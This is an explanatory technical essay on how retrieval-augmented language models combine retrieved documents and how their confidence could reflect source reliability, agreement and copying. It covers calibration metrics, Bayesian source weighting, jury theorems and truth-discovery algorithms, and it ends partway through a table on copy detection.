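# Confidence from source reliability and agreement in retrieval-augmented language models

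## How retrieval-augmented models combine documents, and what their confidence refers to

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one of the likely ones. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing that knowledge normally means training the model again. A retrieval-augmented language model also fetches documents for a query from a collection outside the model and conditions its answer on them. The operator can then update the system by editing the collection, and a reader can look up the documents behind an answer.

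Retrieved documents may be wrong or contradict one another. A person who hears several witnesses considers how often each has been right before and whether their accounts match. A retrieval-augmented model could in principle set its confidence the same way, based on how reliable its sources are and whether they agree.

A source is where a document comes from, such as a website, an author or an account, and one source may supply many documents. Its reliability is the share of its checkable claims that are true. Its reputation is how reliable others think it is, and they may be wrong. A little-known parish newsletter that gets 95 of 100 checkable claims right is more reliable than a celebrated encyclopaedia that gets 80 of 100 right. Sources agree when two or more of them give the same answer to the same question. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the sources are independent, meaning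 that, given the correct answer, an error by one source doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

### Three ways of combining documents

Most retrievers use embeddings. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index, embeds the query when it arrives, and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

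Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the model known as RAG on this footing, with Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their model gets the probability of an answer y to a question x by summing over the fetched documents z:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

Here p(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator, the part that writes, gives the answer when its input is the question and document z alone. The other factor, p(z|x), is the document's weight, which is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the document and question vectors. A closer match gives a larger weight. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) describes the same step as a softmax over retrieval scores, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up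 to one.

Suppose two documents with equal scores give different years for the opening of a bridge, 1912 and 1915, and the generator gives 0.9 to the year in its document and 0.05 to the other year. Then p(1912) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. If a word-for-word copy of the 1912 document is added to the index, each of the three documents gets a weight of one third, and p(1912) rises to about 0.62, although the copy adds no new evidence. The sum rewards agreement, but it counts a copy as much as an independent source. It also ignores who wrote each document. If the 1915 document came from the county archivist instead of an anonymous forum user, but had the same text, the result would be the same because the formula has no term for authorship.

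Lewis and colleagues adjusted the question encoder together with the generator to make correct answers more probable, so the weights came to reflect more than shared vocabulary and favoured passages that help produce correct tokens. Still, the encoder learns only which sort of passage suits which sort of question. It could not learn differences between websites because the whole collection was a single encyclopaedia.

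Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, replaced the sum with a design called Fusion-in-Decoder. An encoder turns each passage into vectors separately, with the question and the passage's title attached. The vectors are then joined into one sequence, and the decoder attends to all of it as it writes the answer. Attention is a weighted average. At every step, the decoder scores how well each vector matches its current state and gives the best matches the most weight. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) writes the design as a = D([E(p₁); …; E(pₙ)]), where E is the encoder, D the decoder and p₁ to pₙ the passages, and notes that the order of the passages doesn't affect the prediction. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 6% on TriviaQA,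 a set of quiz questions, and by 3.5% on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Izacard and Grave took this as evidence that such models are good at combining information from many passages. The input has labelled fields for the question, title and text, but none for the author or site.

That omission matters little when the index contains only Wikipedia. It matters more in *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which builds on Fusion-in-Decoder, because its index held 37 million Wikipedia passages and 350 million passages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Atlas retriever also ranks passages by the dot product of vectors. Izacard and colleagues settled on a training method that teaches the retriever to rank a passage higher when it makes the language model more likely to produce the expected answer. The language model receives the 20 top-ranked passages and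 combines them through attention.

The Atlas paper reports that on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, about 15% of the retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, which made up only about 10% of the index. Wikipedia's share varied widely by subject, from 3% for questions on moral scenarios to 73% for abstract algebra. The retriever seems to have favored Wikipedia where it had more relevant material, which would explain the pattern without a learned preference for the better source.

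RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) presented in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, retrieves again and again while it writes. It cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk it looks up the nearest chunks in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens, measuring nearness by the distance between embeddings from BERT, an older language model whose parameters stay fixed throughout. Each neighbour arrives together with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. An encoder turns the neighbours into vectors Y, and the next chunk draws on them through chunked cross-attention. For a token whose current state is h, the operation is

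softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

where K, Q and V are matrices that training sets. The softmax again produces the weights, and these depend on how well a neighbour's content matches the text in progress. For question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues supplied 20 Wikipedia passages with their titles, so information about a source could enter only as words in a title or a passage.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a small RETRO to find where its gains came from. They sorted tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved neighbour. Where the overlap was five tokens, the model's loss, which is large when the actual next token had a low probability, was only 6% of its loss on tokens with no overlap. Nearly all the benefit of retrieval came from overlapping tokens, and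 Norlund and colleagues describe the model as going into "copy mode". Their database was about 2.5% of the original's size, so a full-scale RETRO may do more than copy. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, rebuilt RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters and did find clear gains on knowledge-heavy tasks and moderately higher factual accuracy in free text. Copying works well when the retrieved text is true, but it also makes the copied words highly probable when the text is false.

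Most current search assistants use a simpler method, putting a ranked list of snippets into the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once, according to *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026). "Deep research" systems search, inspect the results and search again before writing. *IterResearch* (2025) reports that most open-source systems of this kind append everything they retrieve to one growing context. These prompts can include a page's address or its author's name as ordinary text, and the model may respond to them. But there is no longer an explicit p(z|x), and any weight the model gives a source is implicit in its parameters. When a system searches repeatedly, an early page can also influence later queries, so the pages they find may not be independent evidence.

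### The answer follows the index

Izacard and colleagues tested how much the fetched documents matter, compared with what the model already has in its parameters, using questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020. One asked which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for; the answer was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned Atlas (trained it a little further) on 248 such questions with the 2017 answers, then tested it on 806 others. With a 2017 Wikipedia index, it scored 57.7% on the 2017 answers. When they replaced the index with a 2020 one, without retraining the model, it scored 53.1% on the 2020 answers. Accuracy was much lower when the index and answers came from different years: 10.2% on the 2017 answers with the 2020 index, and 1.5% on the 2020 answers with the 2017 index. A comparison model without retrieval scored 12.1% on the 2017 answers and 2.9% on the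 2020 answers.

Lewis and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier with 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With an index from the matching year, RAG correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the indexes were swapped, accuracy was 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

Both teams present this as an advantage, and it does help keep a system up to date. But it also means that the accuracy of the answers depends mostly on the accuracy of the index. The dependence is not total. On Natural Questions, RAG still got 11.8% of answers right when no retrieved document contained the correct answer, presumably by drawing on its parameters. Lewis and colleagues concede that Wikipedia or any other external source "will probably never be entirely factual". Neither team planted false documents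 in its index. An old Wikipedia is merely out of date, but the scoring of passages does not distinguish an outdated page from a false one.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a system answers "Arsenal" and reports 95%. That number could refer to at least three things.

A model's confidence could be the probability it gives its own words, found by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Every language model produces this number, and RAG's p(y|x) is a version of it. It depends on wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Arsenal" and "Arsenal F.C." will appear less confident than one that always uses the short form, even though both give the club the same total probability. As RETRO's copying suggests, the probability can also be high simply because the words appear in a retrieved passage.

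A model's confidence could instead be the probability that the documents support the answer, meaning that they state or imply it. Much of what researchers call fact checking measures support. FEVER, a well-known test used to evaluate both RAG and Atlas, labels a claim "supported" if Wikipedia contains evidence for it. When Lewis and colleagues asked people whether RAG's output was more factual than that of a model without retrieval, they defined factuality as whether trusted external sources could corroborate a statement. Support is sensible to measure and much easier to check than truth, but an answer can be fully supported by an article and still be false, because the article itself may be false.

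From here on, confidence means the probability that the answer is true, which is what a user wants to know. If a model with a 2017 index is asked in 2020 which club Walcott plays for, it may assign a high probability to the string "Arsenal", and the documents may fully support that answer, but it is false because he plays for Everton by then.

Ordinary probability theory connects support with truth:

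p(true) = p(supported) · p(true | supported) + p(unsupported) · p(true | unsupported)

Suppose the documents support an answer with probability 0.95, and that 70% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported answers are true. Then p(true) = 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.675. A system that showed the user 95% would overstate the probability that the answer is true by 27.5 percentage points, even if its estimate of support were exact. Source reliability and agreement affect p(true | supported), which is 0.70 in this example and which the RAG, Atlas and RETRO designs do not explicitly estimate.

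### Measuring whether confidence is any good

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Nobody can check this on a single answer, so researchers measure it across many answers.

The commonest summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect. Here is an invented system that has given ten answers:

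| Stated confidence | Answers | True | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. With so few answers, this figure is mostly noise, since one more correct answer in a group would raise its accuracy by 20 points. How the answers are grouped also affects the result, even on larger sets.

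AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures whether true answers get higher confidence than false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Six of the ten answers are true and four are false, which makes 24 pairs. The true answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs (4 true answers at 90% against 3 false ones at 60%), the false answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

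A system can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gave all ten answers 60% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are true, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so the user would learn nothing about which answers to doubt. If it halved its original figures to 45% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 while its calibration error grew to 0.225. A user needs a good AUROC to decide which answers to check by hand, and needs good calibration as well to act on the percentages themselves.

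Both measures also depend on what the grader counts as a right answer. Suppose the documents supported all six true answers, and two of the four false answers, one in each group, accurately repeated a false document. If the grader counts any supported answer as right, the 90% group scores five out of five and the 60% group three out of five. The calibration error drops from 0.15 to 0.05, even though the answers and stated confidence haven't changed.

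## When agreement between sources is evidence

RAG's sum over documents is a weighted average, so its result can't exceed the largest probability that goes into it. If twenty documents state the same year, and the generator gives that year a probability of 0.9 after reading any one of them, the combined probability is still 0.9. In probability theory, however, two witnesses who are each right nine times out of ten can justify more confidence when they agree than either does alone. How much more depends on how many wrong answers they could have given and on whether one of them got the story from the other.

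### How far one report should move confidence

Take a question with one right answer and n wrong ones. A source of reliability p gives the right answer with probability p. If its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, it gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1−p)/n. Suppose it reports A. The chance of that report was p if A is true and (1−p)/n if A is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of A (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio of those two chances:

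new odds = old odds × np/(1−p)

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, derived the same factor for merging databases that contradict one another.

If a bridge opened in some year from 1910 to 1920, there are eleven possible answers, so n = 10, and each year has odds of 1 to 10 before any report. A report from a source of reliability 0.7 multiplies the odds of the year it names by 10 × 0.7/0.3, or 23.3. This raises them to 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. With no other evidence, then, confidence in an answer equals the reliability of the source.

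The factor is above 1 whenever p is greater than 1/(1+n). On a yes-or-no question, a source must therefore be right more than half the time before its report counts in favour of its answer. With ten possible wrong answers, it only has to be right more than one time in eleven. A source that is right 40% of the time then still multiplies the odds by 6.7, because its errors are spread over ten wrong years while its correct reports all give the same year.

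To combine several reports, one multiplies their factors, which is valid only if the sources are independent. The calculation also assumes that p is known for each source, that errors spread evenly, and that every answer was equally likely at the start. If an answer was implausible at the start (say, a year before the steelworks that made the girders existed), its low starting odds reduce its final odds.

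Dong and colleagues take logarithms so that the factors add instead of multiplying. Each source then has a weight of log(np/(1−p)), and the answer with the largest total weight wins, which is a weighted majority vote. The weight grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a source wrongly rated as perfect would outvote any number of others. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against very high or very low ratings.

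### Three sources against one

Suppose three sources of reliability 0.7 give answer A and one source of reliability 0.95 gives answer B. A simple count is three to one for A. The right confidence depends on the question and on where the three got their answer:

| Situation | A | B | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers, independent sources | 40% | 60% | none |
| Ten possible wrong answers, independent sources | 98% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
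| Ten possible wrong answers, two of A's backers copied the third | 10% | 85% | 4% |

On a yes-or-no question, each of the three sources supporting A contributes a factor of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the three factors multiply to 12.7. The better source, which supports B, contributes a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. B's probability is 19/(19 + 12.7), or about 60%, so the better source slightly outweighs the other three combined.

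If the question is which year the bridge opened, every factor is ten times larger. A has three factors and B has only one, so A's total rises a thousandfold, to about 12,700, while B's rises to 190. The nine years that no source gave keep a value of 1 each. A's probability is therefore 12,700/(12,700 + 190 + 9), or about 98%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, because independent sources are then less likely to make the same mistake. If B is the right year, three sources independently chose the same wrong year. Each had a 0.03 chance of doing so, which makes the chance of all three doing so 0.000027. If A is right, the three sources were correct, as each is 70% of the time, and the better source made one of its rare mistakes. The ratio of A's probability to B's grows with the square of n, the number of possible wrong answers. With two possible wrong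 answers instead of one, A becomes the more likely year, at about 72%.

Now suppose that two of the three sources supporting A copied the third. A copier repeats the original whether it is right or wrong, so once the original is counted, each copy contributes a factor of 1. A is left with a single factor of 23.3 against B's 190, and its probability falls to about 10%, even if the text of the pages is the same as before.

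Dong and colleagues give a similar example using the employers of five researchers. Majority voting among three independent sources gives the right employer for four of the five and a tie for the last. Adding two sources that copy from the least accurate of the three makes the majority wrong about three of the five.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result on this subject comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its modern form. If the members of a group vote independently between two answers, and each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

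If each member of a group is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members, 84% with five, and 92% with eleven. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote does worse than a single member, and with three members it is right 35% of the time. For questions with more than two answers, List and Goodin proved in 2001 that the probability that the most popular answer is right also approaches 1 as the group grows, so long as each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. When errors are spread evenly over n wrong answers, this means each voter must be right more than 1/(1+n) of the time.

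The requirement that all members be equally good matters for a system that fetches whatever pages match a query. Suppose it has one source of reliability 0.95, adds two of reliability 0.7, and goes with the majority. It will be right about 89% of the time, compared with 95% using the first source alone. A weighted vote avoids this loss, because on a yes-or-no question the first source's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two.

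The independence requirement is harder to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that common causes create correlations between sources even when they never communicate. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, use the same concepts, and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

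One can try to repair the theorem by holding the common causes fixed. Given exactly what the witnesses said, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But the theorem also assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and this fails in cases where the witnesses lied convincingly. Dietrich and Spiekermann propose a weaker, formally defined assumption, that the evidence points to the truth more often than to error. Bigger groups still do better on that assumption, but as they grow, the majority's accuracy approaches only about the rate at which the shared evidence points to the truth. If the records that every local historian relies on are misleading for one bridge in ten, adding more historians won't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

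### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a convenient measure of how much correlation costs. If N sources all have the same pairwise correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty pages with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With more pages the figure approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand pages are worth less than two independent sources. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty pages count as 6.9.

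If two sources each have a reliability of 0.7 and their errors are independent, both are wrong 9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 19.5% of the time, and when one is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is 65% instead of 30%.

If twenty such pages all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, treating them as independent gives odds of about 23 million to one that the answer is right. Counting them as 1.9 sources gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. The second figure is far more sensible, but it is only a rule of thumb, because the formula is exact for the variance of an average, while how strongly unanimous agreement supports an answer depends on how the correlation arises.

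The same correlation between pages can justify very different levels of confidence in an answer they all give. For example, twenty pages have a correlation of exactly 0.5 if a coin toss decides whether they all repeat a single hidden original or are all researched independently. If all twenty then give the same answer, they are almost certainly repeating the original, and they justify about 70% confidence, the same as one page would. The correlation is also 0.5 if each page separately has a 71% chance of repeating the hidden original and is otherwise researched independently. In that case, about six of the twenty are independent, though nobody knows which, and their agreement raises confidence to about 97%.

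Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) make this point in general terms in *The problem of dependency*. They separate sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with a shared background such as the same training, and note that all three can produce the same pattern of correlated reports. In one of their examples, two friends say there will be a storm tomorrow, each imperfectly passing on a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. The first friend's report raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one.

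Even when both friends rely on the same forecast, the second adds something, because the first might have garbled it. But a hundred friends with the same forecast could only establish what the forecast was, so the probability of a storm would stay at 80%. Similarly, when retrieved articles are all about one report, their agreement is good evidence of what the report contains but much weaker evidence that the report is right.

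### Whether a follower's agreement counts at all

Philosophers have debated a version of this question in which an outsider must decide between experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argues that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A rule that gives weight to every reliable person would still count them all, because each follower shares the guru's opinions and is therefore exactly as reliable as he is.

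His argument uses the same odds as above. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. Once the outsider has taken X's belief into account, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1. Goldman shows that the factor is still 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement has weight when Y would have been less likely to agree if X had been wrong. This could be because Y witnessed the event separately, or went through X's reasons and checked them for errors.

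A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. John Pollock objected, as Goldman reports, that without evidence to the contrary we may assume that, given the truth of the matter, one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's. Counting how many experts agree would then be a reasonable default. Goldman answered that this is a poor default because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. His answer seems clearly right for web pages on a popular subject, since copying text takes almost no effort.

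Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that deciding by how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that non-independent believers add no weight. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument for the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that in every sense of "dependent", dependent opinions sometimes count.

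Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates Lackey's argument with a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from Beth. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, or has made sure that Beth is good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some evidence. Lackey accepts that his answer adds nothing if he copies it without thinking, but she attributes this to his irrationality, not to his dependence on Beth.

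Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people tell the sex of chickens by their strut, and one person, Dawn, uses head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely. The millions' agreement counts only once, even if they learned the method without any contact with one another. Barnett concludes that the value of a second opinion depends on whether one could have predicted it from the first. If one could have predicted it with certainty, it adds nothing.

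On this account, Chad's checking counts as evidence because he might have disagreed. Suppose the two copiers in the four-source example each catch half of the mistakes in what they copy. Each copier's agreement then doubles the odds of A, and together they raise A's probability from 10% to 32%, far below the 98% that three independent sources would give. Lackey and Barnett would both accept that gain. They still disagree about pure copying, but Goldman's factor determines the calculation in that case, whatever the best explanation of it may be.

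In another of Barnett's cases, someone polls three friends and adopts the most popular answer. That person is more reliable than any one of the friends, but their answer adds nothing for an onlooker who already knows what the three think. Similarly, an aggregator site that publishes the most common figure adds nothing once a system has read the sites it draws on. In a further case, Chad rolls a die and reverses Beth's answer whenever he gets a six. He sometimes disagrees with her, and he is right more often than not, but his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers. So occasional differences between two pages don't show that they are independent.

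For some time, the philosophical debate lacked quantitative estimates. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticises both sides of a related dispute for never estimating how much dependence harms a group, and uses jury theorems to address the question.

### Witnesses of unknown reliability

So far each source's reliability has been known. When it isn't, agreement is evidence about the sources' reliability as well as about the answer. In a simple model, each witness has an even chance of being sound, and always right, or useless, and picking one of the eleven years at random. If one witness names 1912, that year becomes 55% likely, and the probability that the witness is sound stays at 50%. If a second, independent witness also names 1912, the year becomes 94% likely, and the probability that the first witness is sound rises to 86%, because useless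 witnesses would rarely match. On a yes-or-no question they would match half the time, so agreement would raise that probability only to 60%.

Pilditch and colleagues explain that two positive results from different instruments normally confirm a hypothesis more than two from the same instrument. But repeated results from one instrument also suggest that it isn't just producing noise. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found that this second effect can be the larger one, contrary to the common view that varied evidence is better. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the instrument seemed at the start.

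In the simple model, if each witness has an even chance of being sound, the year is 94% likely when two witnesses each report it once and 92% likely when one witness reports it twice. If only one witness in ten is sound, the order reverses, and the year is 33% likely with two witnesses and 59% likely with one.

The model assumes that a useless witness picks a new answer at random every time, so it would be a mistake to apply it to websites without checking how bad sources behave. A website with the wrong year in its database will print that year on every page, so its consistency is not evidence that it is reliable. The result for independent witnesses carries over better. If several little-known sites agree on an unusual detail and none of them had access to the others, their agreement is a good reason to consider them all more reliable. If they share an origin, this reasoning would make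 them all seem more reliable than they are.

### How web pages come to share an error

Copying is the obvious reason that sources agree on a false claim. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) describes an obituary of Steve Jobs that went out to thousands of corporate clients on 28 August 2008, while he was alive, before its publisher retracted it. The paper's other examples include a false report that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy a second time, which made the airline's shares fall sharply before anyone corrected the report.

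A press release has the same effect even when the newsrooms make no errors. If twenty newspapers print a company's figure without checking it, a search returns twenty pages from reputable sources. But the figure is only as reliable as the company, and the pages together count as one source. A system that looks only for duplicate text would miss this if each newspaper reworded the release slightly.

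A popular misconception can also make agreement misleading, even when no source copies another, because errors are no longer spread evenly. In the earlier example of four independent sources and eleven years, suppose that A, if wrong, is a well-known mistake that attracts half of all errors. A source of reliability 0.7 then has a 15% chance of giving A when A is false, up from 3%. Three sources are therefore more likely to agree on A by mistake, and A's probability drops from 98% to about 34%. The sources are still independent in that, given the truth, one source's error makes another's no more likely, so a test for copying would not detect the problem.

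Circular citation is harder to spot than either. Suppose an editor adds 1912 to the bridge's Wikipedia article from memory. A journalist copies the year into a newspaper story, and another editor, seeing that the Wikipedia sentence has no reference, cites the story. The two sources now agree, and the footnote suggests that Wikipedia relied on the newspaper, but the only evidence behind both is the first editor's memory. The article's edit history would show the order of events, but the retrieved passage doesn't include that history. A model whose index combines Wikipedia with general web pages, as the Atlas index did, may well retrieve both the Wikipedia article and the newspaper story.

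Similarity alone doesn't prove that one source copied another. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that two good booksellers will list nearly the same authors and titles because both lists are correct. An independent source that is slow to update can look like a copier, and a source that copies only some of its material can look independent. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, and copy-detection algorithms rely on them.

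### What the theory needs to be told

The formulas are exact, but they need inputs that a search system rarely has. A small error in a reliability score can change the answer. In the yes-or-no version of the four-source example, if the best source's true reliability is 0.85 instead of 0.95, B's probability falls from 60% to 31%. A system would need hundreds of checked claims from that source to distinguish the two figures with much confidence. A source's reliability can also vary by topic, for example between bridges and medicine.

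Second-hand reports are a problem in principle for the standard method, a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables affect which, with a table of probabilities for each). Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has listened to the first two and passes on a summary. The listener hears only Danny. Whether Danny's informants heard the same forecast should matter, but the network can't calculate how much. Somebody has to work that out and enter it in Danny's table by hand. If the table is the same in both cases, Danny's report has the same effect in both. Like Danny's summary, many of the articles a search engine returns combine other articles without disclosing how. Even where the method works in principle, the listener seldom knows who has talked to whom, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the network grows.

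Ordinary uncertainty about copying is easier to include, and its effect is large. In the example with eleven years, the 98% for A assumed that its three backers were certainly independent. If there was instead a 1% chance, before any report came in, that two of them copy the third, A's probability is 84%. With a 10% chance it is 39%, and B becomes the better answer. The drop is steep because three independent sources are extremely unlikely to give the same wrong year, whereas copies of a wrong report always match it. A system can therefore justify very high confidence from agreement only if it has strong grounds to rule out copying. The four reports alone can't provide those grounds, since three copies and three independent findings look the same on a single question. The evidence has to come from how the same sources answer many other questions.

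## Estimating reliability from how often sources agree

Truth discovery algorithms use the answers that a set of sources gave to many questions to jointly estimate the correct answers and each source's reliability. They don't need an answer key, so they are useful when there are thousands of websites, too many to check by hand.

### The truth-discovery loop

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure that most truth discovery algorithms share. The algorithm first gives every source a weight, usually the same one. For each question, it chooses the answer with the largest total weight. It then scores each source by how often that source gave the chosen answers, turns the scores into new weights, and repeats the vote until the answers or the weights stop changing. The reasoning is circular, because the algorithm uses the sources' reliability to choose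 answers and the chosen answers to estimate reliability, but it often works when there are enough questions.

Their example has three sources that report where six politicians were born:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
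| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

In an example from Li and colleagues, Source 2 gives the correct birthplace for all six people. A majority vote wrongly places Obama's birth in Kenya and ends in a three-way tie on Gandhi's birthplace. Li and colleagues present truth discovery as getting all six right.

The loop can reach that result. Suppose each source's weight is 3w − 1, where w is the share of its answers that match the vote. The weight is then zero for a source that matches one time in three, as a random guess among three answers would. Suppose also that the algorithm breaks the Gandhi tie at random and picks Porbandar. Source 1 then matches the vote on two questions, Source 2 on five and Source 3 on four, so their weights become 0, 1.5 and 1. In the second vote, Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.5 to 1. Source 2 now matches the vote on all six questions,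 and further rounds change nothing.

If the tie-break picks Mumbai instead, Source 3 gets the weight of 1.5. The second vote changes Washington's birthplace to Maryland and keeps Obama's as Kenya, and from then on every answer is Source 3's. This outcome is just as stable as the correct one. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three questions, and each agrees with Source 1 on one, so an algorithm that uses only matches cannot distinguish which of the two is more reliable. More questions would usually break this symmetry, but the loop only finds answers and weights that fit each other, and more than one such set may still exist.

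TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, is an early algorithm of this kind. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, give its formulas. If a source's trustworthiness is T, the chance that its value is wrong is 1 − T. TruthFinder multiplies these chances over all the sources that give a value v, takes the negative logarithm, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

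σ(v) = −Σ ln(1 − T)

C(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γσ(v)))

Each source's new T is the average C of the values it gave. The algorithm also raises σ(v) when similar values have support, so a bookshop that lists two authors for a book lends some support to a list with those two and a third. The constant γ damps the scores to allow for sources that copy one another, but it applies equally to every value, whether or not the sources that gave it copied.

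These scores rank the values but do not work as probabilities. Because σ(v) is never negative here, any value a source gives scores at least 0.5, even when it contradicts another value. In an example from Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, three sources name three different employers for one researcher, and TruthFinder scores them 0.50071, 0.50067 and 0.50065. These scores add up to 1.5, although at most one employer is right. TruthFinder picked the correct employer for only one of the four researchers in the example, while a method that models copying picked three. Four researchers are too few to judge an algorithm, and TruthFinder reached 98% precision on a larger set of book listings. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 algorithms and found that none was consistently best.

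Dong and colleagues replace these scores with the Bayesian weights of the previous section, log(np/(1−p)), so the results for each question are probabilities that add up to one. They estimate a source's p as the average probability of the values it gives. A source therefore gets 0.6 credit for an answer that is 60% likely to be true, whereas a simpler loop would give it full credit if that answer won.

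When a question has several right answers, a source can err by omitting some of them as well as by giving wrong ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which three sites list the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB correctly names three actors. Netflix names only one of them. An invented site, BadSource.com, names two of the three and adds Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. A majority vote removes Depp but also Rupert Grint, whom only IMDB lists, while accepting every actor named by at least one site keeps both.

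If omitting an actor counts as denying that they were in the cast, Netflix and BadSource.com are each right in half of their judgements, so they get the same accuracy score. Zhao and colleagues score omissions and false claims separately, which lets them treat a claim from a source like Netflix as strong evidence and an omission as only weak evidence. The same distinction would matter for a search assistant that compiles a list from several pages.

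### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

None of this helps if the sources copy one another. To detect copying, Dong and colleagues compare sources in pairs and sort the questions that both answer by whether the sources give the same true answer, the same false answer, or different answers. They then calculate how likely each result would be if the sources were independent and if one copied the other.

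Take two sources of reliability 0.7 and questions with ten possible wrong answers, and suppose that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The chances for each question are:

| Result | If independent | If one copies | Factor for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.490 | 0.658 | 1.3 |
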